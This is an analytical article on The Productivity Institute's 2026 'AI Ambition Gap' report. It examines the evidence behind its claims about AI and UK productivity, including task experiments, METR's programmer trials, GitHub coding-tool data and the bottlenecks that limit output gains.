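# The Productivity Institute's 2026 report on AI investment and UK productivity

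## What the report claims and who produced it

*The AI Ambition Gap* is a report on artificial intelligence (AI) and business productivity by The Productivity Institute (TPI), a British research organisation headquartered at the University of Manchester. Bytes Technology Group, which resells software to British firms and public bodies, commissioned the report. Productivity is the amount a firm or country produces for the work and other resources it uses. The researchers conclude that businesses are investing in AI far faster than they can turn it into productivity gains, according to TPI's announcement of 29 October 2026, *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*. UK productivity growth could be 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year higher if British businesses closed the gap between what AI could do for them and what they get from it.

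The headline exists in two versions. TPI's own uses "investing", while the press release on a financial news site, *Businesses are buying AI faster than they can make it pay* (2026), uses "buying" and credits the research to the University of Manchester. "Buying" is probably closer to what the researchers mean, which is that firms' AI purchases have outpaced the rest of their investment. That other investment includes training staff and reorganising departments, and TPI's main recommendation is that firms do more of it.

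### The institute

TPI is funded mainly by public money. The Economic and Social Research Council, the public body that funds social science in the UK, provided £26 million of its initial funding, and Alliance Manchester Business School, which hosts TPI, added £6 million together with its partner institutions, according to the school's *Alliance MBS hosts new £32m Productivity Institute*. This funding covered five years from 1 September 2020. The council was still funding TPI in April 2026, when O'Mahony and van Ark (2026) drew together some 80 papers from TPI's research programme in *Aligning Resources for Productivity*. Bart van Ark led TPI when it was founded.

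King's Business School's *Productivity Institute* lists eight participating universities: Manchester, Cambridge, Cardiff, Glasgow, King's College London, Queen's Belfast, Sheffield and Warwick. Other research bodies, including the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, bring the number of partners to ten. The Productivity Institute's *Our Partners* also lists companies as "strategic partners", with whom TPI tries to improve productivity inside firms. A commission from a company is therefore close to TPI's ordinary work, though it differs from a research council grant.

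### The argument

The report starts with individual tasks, many of which AI makes much quicker. The researchers cite customer-support staff who resolved 14% more queries an hour with an AI assistant, and professionals who finished writing and analysis tasks 40% faster.

According to The Productivity Institute, the gains from AI shrink on the way from a task to a whole job, from a team to the organisation, and from the organisation to the wider economy. The main example is software development. With AI tools, developers' output of code more than triples, but the amount of software they release rises by only 30%, because people still have to check, test and launch it. For organisations in general, the researchers point to shallow use of AI. Nearly nine in ten use it somewhere, but only 6% of firms get 5% or more of their profits from it.

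The idea that gains shrink at each higher level is an interpretation that joins several separate findings. It may well be right, but no single study tracked a 40% gain as it shrank. The figures measure different quantities, such as queries resolved per hour and shares of profit, for different people and firms, so subtracting one from another can't show how much of a gain was lost in between. The software example comes closest to following one gain, because writing code and releasing software are stages of the same process.

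TPI sees management as more of a cause than the technology. It says leaders should set a clear direction, create incentives for change and give staff the skills and confidence to experiment safely. Above all, they should redesign whole workflows by changing how work is ordered, divided and checked. If a firm adds AI to only one step, that step gets faster, but more work often piles up before the next one.

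The researchers call the shortfall the *AI ambition gap*, meaning the difference between what AI could do for a business and what the business actually gets from it. The announcement treats this gap and the headline claim as the same thing, but the headline claim compares results with investment rather than with potential. On TPI's definition, a firm that has never bought an AI tool has an ambition gap, perhaps a very wide one, even though it has not invested too fast. A firm that pays for a few licences, uses them well on one narrow job and earns the money back within months also has a gap, because most of the potential is still untouched.

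The gap is also hard to measure. A firm's accounts can show what it spent on licences, and its managers can, with more effort, work out what it got for them. But what AI *could* do for the firm is an estimate, which rises whenever the tools improve. The gap can therefore widen even in a year when managers do everything TPI recommends, if the tools improve faster than the firm can reorganise around them. The concept may still be useful, but a wide gap is not by itself proof of bad management.

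The researchers consider the UK well placed because, of the six countries they compared, it has the largest share of workers in jobs that AI is likely to help with rather than take over. Economics Observatory's *Is the UK economy well placed to benefit from artificial intelligence?*, from November 2026, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons: the country's reliance on services, its fairly light regulation of new technology, and a labour market in which firms have more to gain from replacing people with machines. The last reason is in tension with TPI's, since it expects gains from replacing workers rather than helping them. Both could be true of different jobs, though the difference would matter to workers.

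The last claim is the estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year, which made the headlines and needs the most explanation.

### What half a point a year means

Economists use "productivity" for two measures. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked or, in some statistics, per worker. The familiar national figure is labour productivity, measured as gross domestic product (the value of everything a country produces) per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting what extra labour and extra capital (buildings, equipment and software) contributed.

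An invented example shows the difference. An office produces £1,000,000 worth of services in a year from 20,000 hours of work, or £50 an hour. It then buys computers and software that increase its capital by 6%, and in the following year, with the same hours, it produces £1,030,000, or £51.50 an hour. Its labour productivity has grown by 3%. To get total factor productivity, economists weight the growth of each input by its share of income. If a third of the income goes to capital and two thirds to labour, the sum is:

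total factor productivity growth = 3% − (1/3 × 6%) − (2/3 × 0%) = 1%

More equipment accounts for 2% of growth, and the remaining 1% comes from making better use of everything. Now suppose that the office's labour productivity had grown by only 2.5% the year before. Growth has gone from 2.5% to 3%, a rise of 0.5 *percentage points*, which is the unit for differences between two rates. (In relative terms the growth rate has risen by a fifth, and this is how half a point can sound like either very little or a great deal.)

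TPI's estimate is a difference between growth rates in this sense. The headline version is for "productivity", with no indication of which kind. This matters because firms that buy a lot of AI software and equipment have more capital per worker, which can raise output per hour even if they get no better at using what they have.

An extra half point of productivity growth is hardly visible in a single year, but it compounds. If output per hour were growing by 1% a year, an extra 0.5 points every year would leave it about 5% higher after a decade than it would have been, and an extra 0.7 points about 7% higher. That would matter much more to the UK than to a country with healthy growth, because UK productivity growth has been weak for so long.

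O'Mahony and van Ark date the UK's weak productivity growth to the mid-2000s. After the 2008 financial crisis, productivity growth slowed more in the UK, and for longer, than in most comparable economies, and it stayed weak after the pandemic. Other rich countries slowed too, though the United States has slowed less than most in recent years. In the UK, slow growth has meant that real wages (wages after inflation) have risen little for much of the past decade. It has also held back tax revenue while demands on public spending have risen, and income gaps between regions have widened.

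The causes are still debated, and no single one is enough to explain what happened. Glass and co-authors, who reviewed the literature and surveyed experts, point to insufficient investment, poor infrastructure, limited workforce skills and poor management. O'Mahony and van Ark add that good practices spread slowly between British firms and places, and that policy is fragmented. Several of these problems are shortages of things that TPI now says firms need to make AI pay. This gives reasons both to believe and to doubt the estimate. If weak management and skills keep the gap open, the potential gain from fixing them is large, but the UK has had these weaknesses for most of the past twenty years and has not found them easy to fix.

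*Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026), a commentary for company directors, reports the Bank of England's findings from its regular survey of UK businesses. Firms in the survey estimate that AI has raised their productivity, measured as output per worker, by around 0.5% over the past three years, which the Bank puts at about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. Even the low end of TPI's range would bring roughly as much each year as those firms report for all three years. This gap doesn't rule out TPI's estimate, because the Bank's figure covers what AI has done so far, while TPI's covers what it could do if firms used it well.

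### Where the evidence comes from

The researchers reviewed recent evidence on AI and productivity from around the world and interviewed experts from business, academia and government.

A review of this sort can combine evidence that no single experiment could collect, from AI's effect on individual support workers to its effect on the national accounts. Its conclusions depend on which studies the reviewers choose and on whether results from one country or one kind of firm hold elsewhere. Interviews can help with this, because an executive who has watched an AI project stall may know why it stalled, which a survey with fixed answers may miss. But interviews cannot establish how many firms are affected, how much money is involved or how large the gains are.

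The claim most British readers will take from the headline, that *UK* firms are investing in AI faster than it pays, therefore rests largely on international evidence. Testing it directly would require data from a sample of British firms on how much each spent on AI over several years and how much AI changed its output or profit over the same period. The company figures in TPI's announcement cover how many organisations use AI, how many hours a week their workers use it, how many have got beyond pilot projects and how many draw a noticeable profit from it. These figures give good reasons to think that returns are thin, but they do not measure spending, so they cannot show whether it is growing faster than returns.

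International surveys often include British firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), for instance, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia about what AI had done at their own firms over the past three years. But the UK result may differ from the four-country average, and it is hard to guess in which direction. There is a fair argument that the general pattern applies to the UK, because the tools and the need for somebody to check their work are much the same everywhere. However, British management and investment have been weak by international standards, which might make the shortfall worse than the average, while the large share of services in the economy might make it smaller.

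Some British evidence exists. In the same month as TPI's announcement, the government published the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), a survey with follow-up interviews. It covers firms' spending on AI, their planned investment, and the effects on operating costs and productivity, which is much closer to the comparison in TPI's headline.

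Even a perfect questionnaire would be limited by the fact that many firms do not formally monitor their productivity. Alliance Manchester Business School's *The Productivity Institute* cites 2022 research that put the share at 60% of small and medium-sized enterprises. Some managers find monitoring too complex and others do not see the point. If the owner of such a firm tells an interviewer that AI has raised productivity, or that it has made no difference, the answer may be right, but it is also possible that nobody checked.

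### The sponsor's interest

It matters that Bytes paid for the review, because a review depends so much on what the reviewers select and emphasise. Bytes is in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies listed in London. Bytes Technology Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) describes it as a "value-added IT reseller" with nearly 6,000 customers in the private and public sectors. It billed them £2.3 billion in the year to February 2026, and most of that money goes to the companies that make the software. Bytes keeps a margin, often with a rebate from the software maker, or takes a fee where the maker bills the customer directly. It also sells consultancy and support. It is one of Microsoft's largest UK partners by revenue, and it reports strong interest among its customers in Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

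Bytes earns more when British organisations buy more AI. But TPI found that firms are buying AI faster than they can make it profitable, and that only 6% of them get much profit from it. These findings give a finance director a reason to delay the next order of licences, so they don't fit the suspicion that Bytes paid for a report to encourage AI purchases. They would be a strange message for Bytes to endorse if its only aim were to sell more Copilot subscriptions.

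Bytes Technology Group also sells services, and its licence business is becoming harder to profit from. In 2025/26 the amount it billed rose by 11.5%, but its gross profit rose by only 2.4% and its operating profit fell by 5.6%, which management attributes partly to changes in Microsoft's incentive payments. The company is now expanding its services, and the chair's statement includes "identifying use cases for AI adoption" among the things it wants to do for customers. The chief executive, Sam Mudd, adds that the skills to manage new technology are in short supply, so organisations rely more and more on their IT partners. A customer who concludes from TPI's report that AI could do far more for the business, but that buying software won't be enough, is a very good prospect for a company that also sells help with using it.

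None of this is evidence that Bytes shaped a finding. On the role of management there is even some evidence that it did not, because TPI held much the same view before the report came out. O'Mahony and van Ark wrote in April 2026, in a synthesis of work that the research council had paid for, that technology without skills and investment without organisational change tend to deliver limited returns. The conclusion is TPI's own and owes nothing to the commission. (One might add that researchers who already hold a view will find it easier to see in the next batch of studies. But that is a hazard of all reviews, whoever pays.)

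A sponsor's interest would do more harm if it influenced the estimate of what AI *could* do for British business. By definition, raising that estimate widens the ambition gap, even if nothing changes in any firm. A wider gap strengthens the case for paying for help to close it, which Bytes sells.

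## Experiments on single tasks

TPI does not name the studies behind its two results, but the figures match two papers from 2023. The 14% rise in customer queries resolved per hour comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work*, a study of support staff at a software company. The 40% time saving comes from Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, in which professionals wrote short documents with ChatGPT. Other details also match, as the first study found the biggest gains among less experienced staff and the second found that quality improved as well as speed. McKinsey's article *The new productivity paradox* gives the same percentages and cites both papers.

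The two percentages are on different scales. Resolving 14% more queries an hour means spending about 12% less time on each, and taking 40% less time over a document means writing about 67% more documents an hour. On either scale, the gap between the two results is wider than the gap between 14% and 40%.

### Customer support

The company in the first study is one of the largest in the United States, and its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small-business owners by online chat. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some agents an assistant based on GPT, the family of language models that later powered ChatGPT. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past conversations and marked the ones that the company's best agents handled. Agents could ignore the suggestions,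 and on average they followed 38% of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had records for 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the tool. This was a staggered rollout, which means that agents started in different months, and chance did not decide who went first. The supplier had only two people to run the training sessions and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. The researchers compared the change in an agent's output after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents who did not have it. In simplified form, their equation is:

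queries resolved per hour = agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of experience + β × (1 with the tool, 0 without) + error

The researchers wanted to estimate β, the effect of having the tool, and the other terms make a large difference to the estimate. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 queries an hour, almost 50% more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never got it, but the agents who got it were already resolving 2.0 before they had it. The estimated effect was 24% when the researchers adjusted only for month and location, and 15% when they also adjusted for each agent's usual level and experience.

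Managers chose who went to the training sessions, and they may have sent people who were about to improve anyway. A small pilot in August 2020 gives some reassurance, because the company picked about half of some 50 workers at random and the 22 treated agents whom the researchers could identify made gains of a similar size. However, the researchers did not know who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 with all the other agents, which loses much of the benefit of randomisation.

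On average, quality did not fall as agents sped up. The share of chats in which the problem was solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction stayed the same. Each chat took 8.5% less time, but agents handled about 15% more chats per hour, so they were also handling more chats at once.

The assistant helped weak agents much more than strong ones. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more queries an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The assistant probably passed on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from it. Agents who had used the assistant still did better than their old level during outages, when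 it gave no suggestions, so some of the improvement came from real learning.

TPI's 14% comes from the working paper. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 15%, using a sample with seven fewer agents. The more important revision, especially for a company whose support staff are mostly veterans, concerns experienced and highly skilled workers. The working paper's abstract reports minimal effects on them, while the published abstract reports small gains in speed and small declines in quality.

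Newer evidence from China also suggests that weaker agents rely on such tools more. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the online retailer Alibaba, the lowest-performing fifth of agents followed 39% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for the highest-performing fifth. At the American company, experienced agents also followed fewer suggestions at first, but they had caught up by the end of the study.

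### Professional writing

For a randomised experiment in early 2023, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 graduates online, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each participant completed two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience of signing up.

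Participants without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task, and those with it took about 11 minutes less, a reduction of 40%. Experienced professionals graded the documents from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. The average grade was 3.8 without ChatGPT and 4.5 with it, and the researchers put the improvement at 18%.

As in the support study, the weakest participants gained most. People with low grades on the first task improved by one to two points, while people with high grades kept their grades. Both groups saved about ten minutes. These results compare weak and strong writers but provide little evidence about beginners, because participants had on average about ten years' experience in their occupations.

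ChatGPT did most of the work. Participants who used it got no better grades than the researchers got by submitting its raw output. The two versions of the paper give very different figures for how many participants submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. In the working paper, which has 444 participants and a time saving of 37%, Noy and Zhang report that 68% of the treated group did so. In the later version, published in *Science*, they report that only 33% did, while another 53% edited the answer first. But those who edited spent only about three minutes, mostly on superficial changes, and the time they spent was unrelated to their grades.

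TPI calls these "writing and analysis tasks", but the closest task to analysis on the researchers' list was writing an analysis plan. The tasks also suited ChatGPT because a short prompt could describe each one completely and none required precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang expected somewhat smaller effects in real jobs for these reasons. When they contacted participants again two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use to them, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

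Both results are fairly typical of the research that followed. *AI and jobs*, a literature review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, which take place in real workplaces. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks. The reviewers call a task complex if it scores high on at least three of four measures: how much knowledge it needs, how vague its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks and how much it depends on context. Much professional work is complex in this sense, and the evidence is mixed on whether weaker or stronger workers gain more on complex tasks.

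### Experienced programmers

One well-known trial tested AI on harder work and found that it reduced productivity. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 programmers who maintain large, free software projects. Each programmer listed real jobs that their project needed, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. The 246 jobs averaged two hours each. Most participants used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

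The researchers measured the effect on time as:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed that it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years and knew them extremely well, and much of that knowledge was not written down where an AI could find it. This fits the support study, in which the best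 agents also gained nothing from the tool.

The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been slight. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. I trust the gap between participants' beliefs and the measured effect more than the slowdown itself because the gap is so large. It is a reason for caution with any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

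The slowdown doesn't seem to have lasted. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. Ten of them had been in the first trial, and in the second they took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI helped.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back jobs that they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. These are the jobs on which AI would have saved the most time. It also became harder to measure how long jobs took,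 because people worked on something else while the AI was running. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up programmers more by early 2026 than a year before, but its trial is very weak evidence of how much.

### How far the tools have moved

The experiments described so far all tested tools that are now outdated. The support assistant dates from 2020, the writing experiment used the ChatGPT of early 2023, and even METR's first trial took place before programmers widely used AI agents, which are programs that carry out long jobs by themselves.

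The Remote Labor Index gives an idea of the change since then. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test whether AI agents could complete real, paid freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

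The index measures what AI can do alone, so it does not say how much time a person would save by using it. An invented example shows how the two are connected. Suppose a project takes a professional ten hours, and that checking an agent's attempt takes one hour. If the attempt is good enough the professional uses it, and otherwise starts again from nothing. The average time per project is:

1 hour + (share of failed attempts × 10 hours)

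With a success rate of 2.5% this comes to 10.75 hours, so the professional would have finished sooner without the agent. With 41.3% it comes to about 6.9 hours, a saving of almost a third. The agent still fails more than half the time, but it is now worth trying. A similar improvement may explain why METR's programmers lost time in early 2025 and probably saved time a year later, although they worked alongside the AI rather than handing over whole projects.

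Trials with tools this good are hard to run, for the reasons METR found, so recent estimates often come from modelling instead. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. He assumed that a line of code is still worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with the result. Still, TPI's two figures probably understate what current tools could do on the same tasks.

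### What a task experiment leaves out

Experiments are better than any survey at separating the effects of AI from mere correlation. Companies that adopt AI differ from those that don't, often in ways that would have made them more productive anyway. If researchers decide at random who gets the tool, or which jobs they can use it for, these differences even out on average. The experiment then measures the effect of that AI tool on that task for people like the participants.

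None of these studies compared the cost of software and training with any extra revenue, so they don't show whether AI raised profits. At the support company, faster work may not raise profit by itself, because customers don't have more software problems when agents solve them faster. To profit from the 15% gain, the company would have to pay for fewer hours of support or use the time saved to offer customers something they would pay for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell whether it did either, because they had no data on wages, the skills of new recruits or how many people the company wanted to employ.

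Demand could also grow when AI makes a service cheaper. Noy and Zhang thought this could happen on a large scale with programming but were less sure about advertising. An experiment on a few hundred people can't test this, because so few people don't affect prices.

The experiments also mostly leave out effects on colleagues. METR's first trial counted the time a programmer spent on a job, including corrections after another programmer's review, but not the reviewer's time. If code written with AI took longer to review, the trial would have missed the extra time. In the support study, the assistant learned from the conversations of the best agents, but those agents increasingly followed its suggestions instead of working out their own answers. Other agents could therefore learn less from later versions. Some experiments do look at teams. McKinsey cites one in which individuals with AI matched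 pairs working without it, but it too covered only one kind of task, product development.

Even for a single worker, AI may increase the speed of work more than its value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, such as programmers and researchers, between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One reason is that people start doing things that AI makes easy but that matter little. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive display of data that would once have taken days, even though the project hardly needs one. Few of the people METR emailed replied, and METR suspects that the highest answers are exaggerated, but an experiment that only times a fixed task would not measure the difference between speed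 and value at all.

The time savings also apply to only part of the working week. In the writing experiment, ChatGPT cut the time spent on documents by 40%, so a manager who spends a tenth of the week on similar documents would save 4% of the week. Economists who use task savings to estimate national growth have to make the same adjustment for every occupation.

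## Why faster tasks do not add up to higher output

The clearest evidence that gains shrink between individual tasks and final output is The Productivity Institute's (TPI) software example, in which AI more than triples the code that developers write but raises releases by only 30%. TPI names no source for the example, but it very probably comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026). *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports the same 30% and also attributes the shortfall to the human work that follows coding.

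### Writing code and releasing it

The three economists used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code, to compare three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, from early 2025, write and edit code while the developer watches and approves. Autonomous agents, from May 2025, complete whole tasks on their own. Microsoft supplied confidential data on who used its Copilot tools, and the researchers identified users of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from traces those tools leave in public projects.

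The study compared the change in output of each person who took up a tool with that of a similar developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier, when hidden use of AI was less likely. The main results are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting was over. In the table, a commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a proposal to change a shared project, which colleagues review before the changes are added, and a release is a packaged version of the software for people to use.

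| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

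TPI describes the growth in code as "more than three times as much", which matches only the increase in the number of files. Commits, the researchers' main measure of coding, rose to slightly less than three times their earlier level, while lines of code rose to more than seventeen times theirs. Counting lines exaggerates the gain because agents tend to write longer code than people do for the same purpose.

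The last column adds gains from different groups of developers, so no single group experienced the total. The 30% for releases combines a 10% gain among people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with a 20% gain among those who adopted agents in 2025. Autonomous agents contribute nothing to the total because they can't release software themselves. The estimated gain varies a lot by tool. Developers who adopted Claude Code made 29% more releases, while the increase was close to zero for Codex and GitHub's own interactive agent.

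People may start using a new tool just when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look effective. The researchers tested for this with two products that contain no AI. A paid GitHub plan had no lasting effect on commits, and a popular packaging tool was associated with a 23% rise, compared with 109% for interactive agents. So the effect on coding looks real, though its exact size is uncertain.

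I am less sure about the 30%. Demirer and colleagues counted releases, and TPI reported this as "30% more software". If each release contains more new features than before, the amount of software reaching users has grown by more than 30%. The release figures also leave out most of the developers, since only those who had released something in the weeks before adoption could be compared with their own past. All the projects were public, so the study misses the internal systems that banks, retailers and most of TPI's likely readers pay developers to build.

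Evidence from app stores, by contrast, suggests an even smaller gain. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the agents arrived to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in either Apple's or Google's store. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the additional apps are poor or people have no more time to look for apps than before.

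### When one stage sets the pace

In a hypothetical team of ten developers, five write new features and five check and release them. Each person gets through two features a week, so ten reach customers. The firm then buys an AI tool that triples the writers' output to 30 features a week but helps the checkers much less, so they can handle only 13. Releases rise by 30%, from 10 to 13, and the other 17 features wait. If the tool improves until the writers produce 100 features a week, the team will still release 13.

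This is a *bottleneck* in its strictest form: the slowest stage limits the output of the whole process. Demirer and colleagues used a looser version, in which extra code can make up for a lack of checking to some extent. Suppose that output at one stage grows to A times its old level, while people's effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then grows by a factor of:

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

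θ measures how strongly output at the next stage responds to the material coming in, and σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily more material can replace human effort. As σ approaches zero, extra material can't replace any effort, as with the ten developers. The researchers found that a θ of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25 came closest to their results for autocomplete. With these values, tripling output at one stage raises output by 53% at the next and 30% at the one after that. Even an infinite amount of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%.

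The researchers call this model highly stylised, and it has only two adjustable numbers, which they assumed to be the same at every stage. They also fitted it only to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. For interactive agents, it predicts much too little growth in files, commits and pull requests, because agents also help with those stages. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over more of the later work. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that AI isn't good at yet, so the remaining work is not all a matter of judgement.

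A stage can also slow everything down before it reaches its limit, because work doesn't arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a piece of work spends waiting and being checked is:

1 ÷ (number the checker can handle per day − number arriving per day)

A checker who can handle ten changes a day and receives eight takes half a day, on average, to return each one. If AI helps writers submit 9.5 a day, the average rises to two days, so an increase of less than a fifth in submissions makes the wait four times as long. Faulty work lengthens the wait further because it rejoins the queue after correction. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes this pattern in software, where review queues lengthen as people discover more defects at later stages.

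One medium-sized software firm got further than these examples suggest. In June 2025, its technology chief told staff to double the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the product) per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and found that the firm reached the target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept growing with use. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

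The firm managed this by changing how it reviewed code. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved work without comment. The share of changes that the firm later had to reverse or fix stayed flat. Either much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, or the harm has yet to appear, for instance in developers who no longer know their colleagues' code. The result is compatible with the GitHub study, where pull requests grew to 2.5 times their old level but releases to only 1.3 times. He and colleagues did not track the work's effect on sales. They regard the firm as a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools, and even there the gain was barely visible in its older code.

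### Where the saved time goes

Most people don't work on a production line, and for them the limit is the share of the week that AI doesn't touch. Take a task that fills 25% of working time, and suppose AI shortens it by 40%, as in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. This frees 10% of the week. If the worker uses all of it to produce more, output per hour becomes:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.25 × 0.40) = 1 ÷ 0.90 = 1.11

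If AI saves 10% of a worker's week on a task that used to take a quarter of it, output per hour can rise by about 11%. If checking what the AI wrote takes 4% of the week, the worker needs 94% of the old time for the old output, and the gain falls to about 6%. If the rest of the saved time turns into longer breaks, output per hour doesn't rise. Even if AI did the whole task instantly and perfectly, the gain would be at most 33%, because the other three quarters of the week's work would take as long as before.

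Losing four points out of ten to checking is plausible. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists in the US and the UK, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In an interview published the following month (Gamble 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*), Codreanu said the size of what he called the "verification tax" had surprised him. Among scientists who save time with AI, 88% spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and nearly half spend more than a quarter.

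The scientists put most of their saved time back into research, but about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of the work in the past two years. About 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and nearly a quarter said that physical experiments or data collection held them back. A chemist can get fifty plausible ideas from an AI in an afternoon but still have only one laboratory to test them in. Codreanu expects faster progress in fields such as computer science, where researchers can run the whole test on a computer, although they can still run short of computing power and good data.

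A longer list of ideas could lead to more discoveries from the same number of experiments if AI also helps scientists choose better ones. But the survey did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, and about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them towards safer projects. The hours saved are also the scientists' own estimates, and the programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Google, which sells AI, ran the study with researchers at MIT. This gives some reason to doubt the seven hours, but less reason to doubt the bottlenecks, since reporting them does not promote Google's products.

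In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 about their use of AI chatbots. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, which don't depend on people's impressions. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, software development and teaching. They found no difference between users and non-users in how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. This held even for people who used chatbots every day and reported large benefits.

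One reason is that the time savings were small, averaging 3% in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study. Another is that chatbots also created work. Where employers had active AI initiatives, roughly 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with pupils who had used one.

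However, pay and hours are poor measures of output. If an accountant gets 3% more done in the same hours for the same salary, productivity rises, but the gain goes to the employer or the clients and does not appear in the Danish registers. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check for this because their data on firms' revenue stopped in 2022. Even if half of a 3% saving had gone into pay, the effect would have been too small for the 2026 version to rule out. The study is strong evidence against a large early change in earnings, but provides little evidence on whether firms produced more. It also ends in December 2024, before the agents in the GitHub study existed.

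### The ladder of leakage

In *AI and productivity*, the economist Tera Allas describes six steps between a single task and the whole economy, and a way the gain from a faster task can be lost at each step. She calls this the "ladder of leakage".

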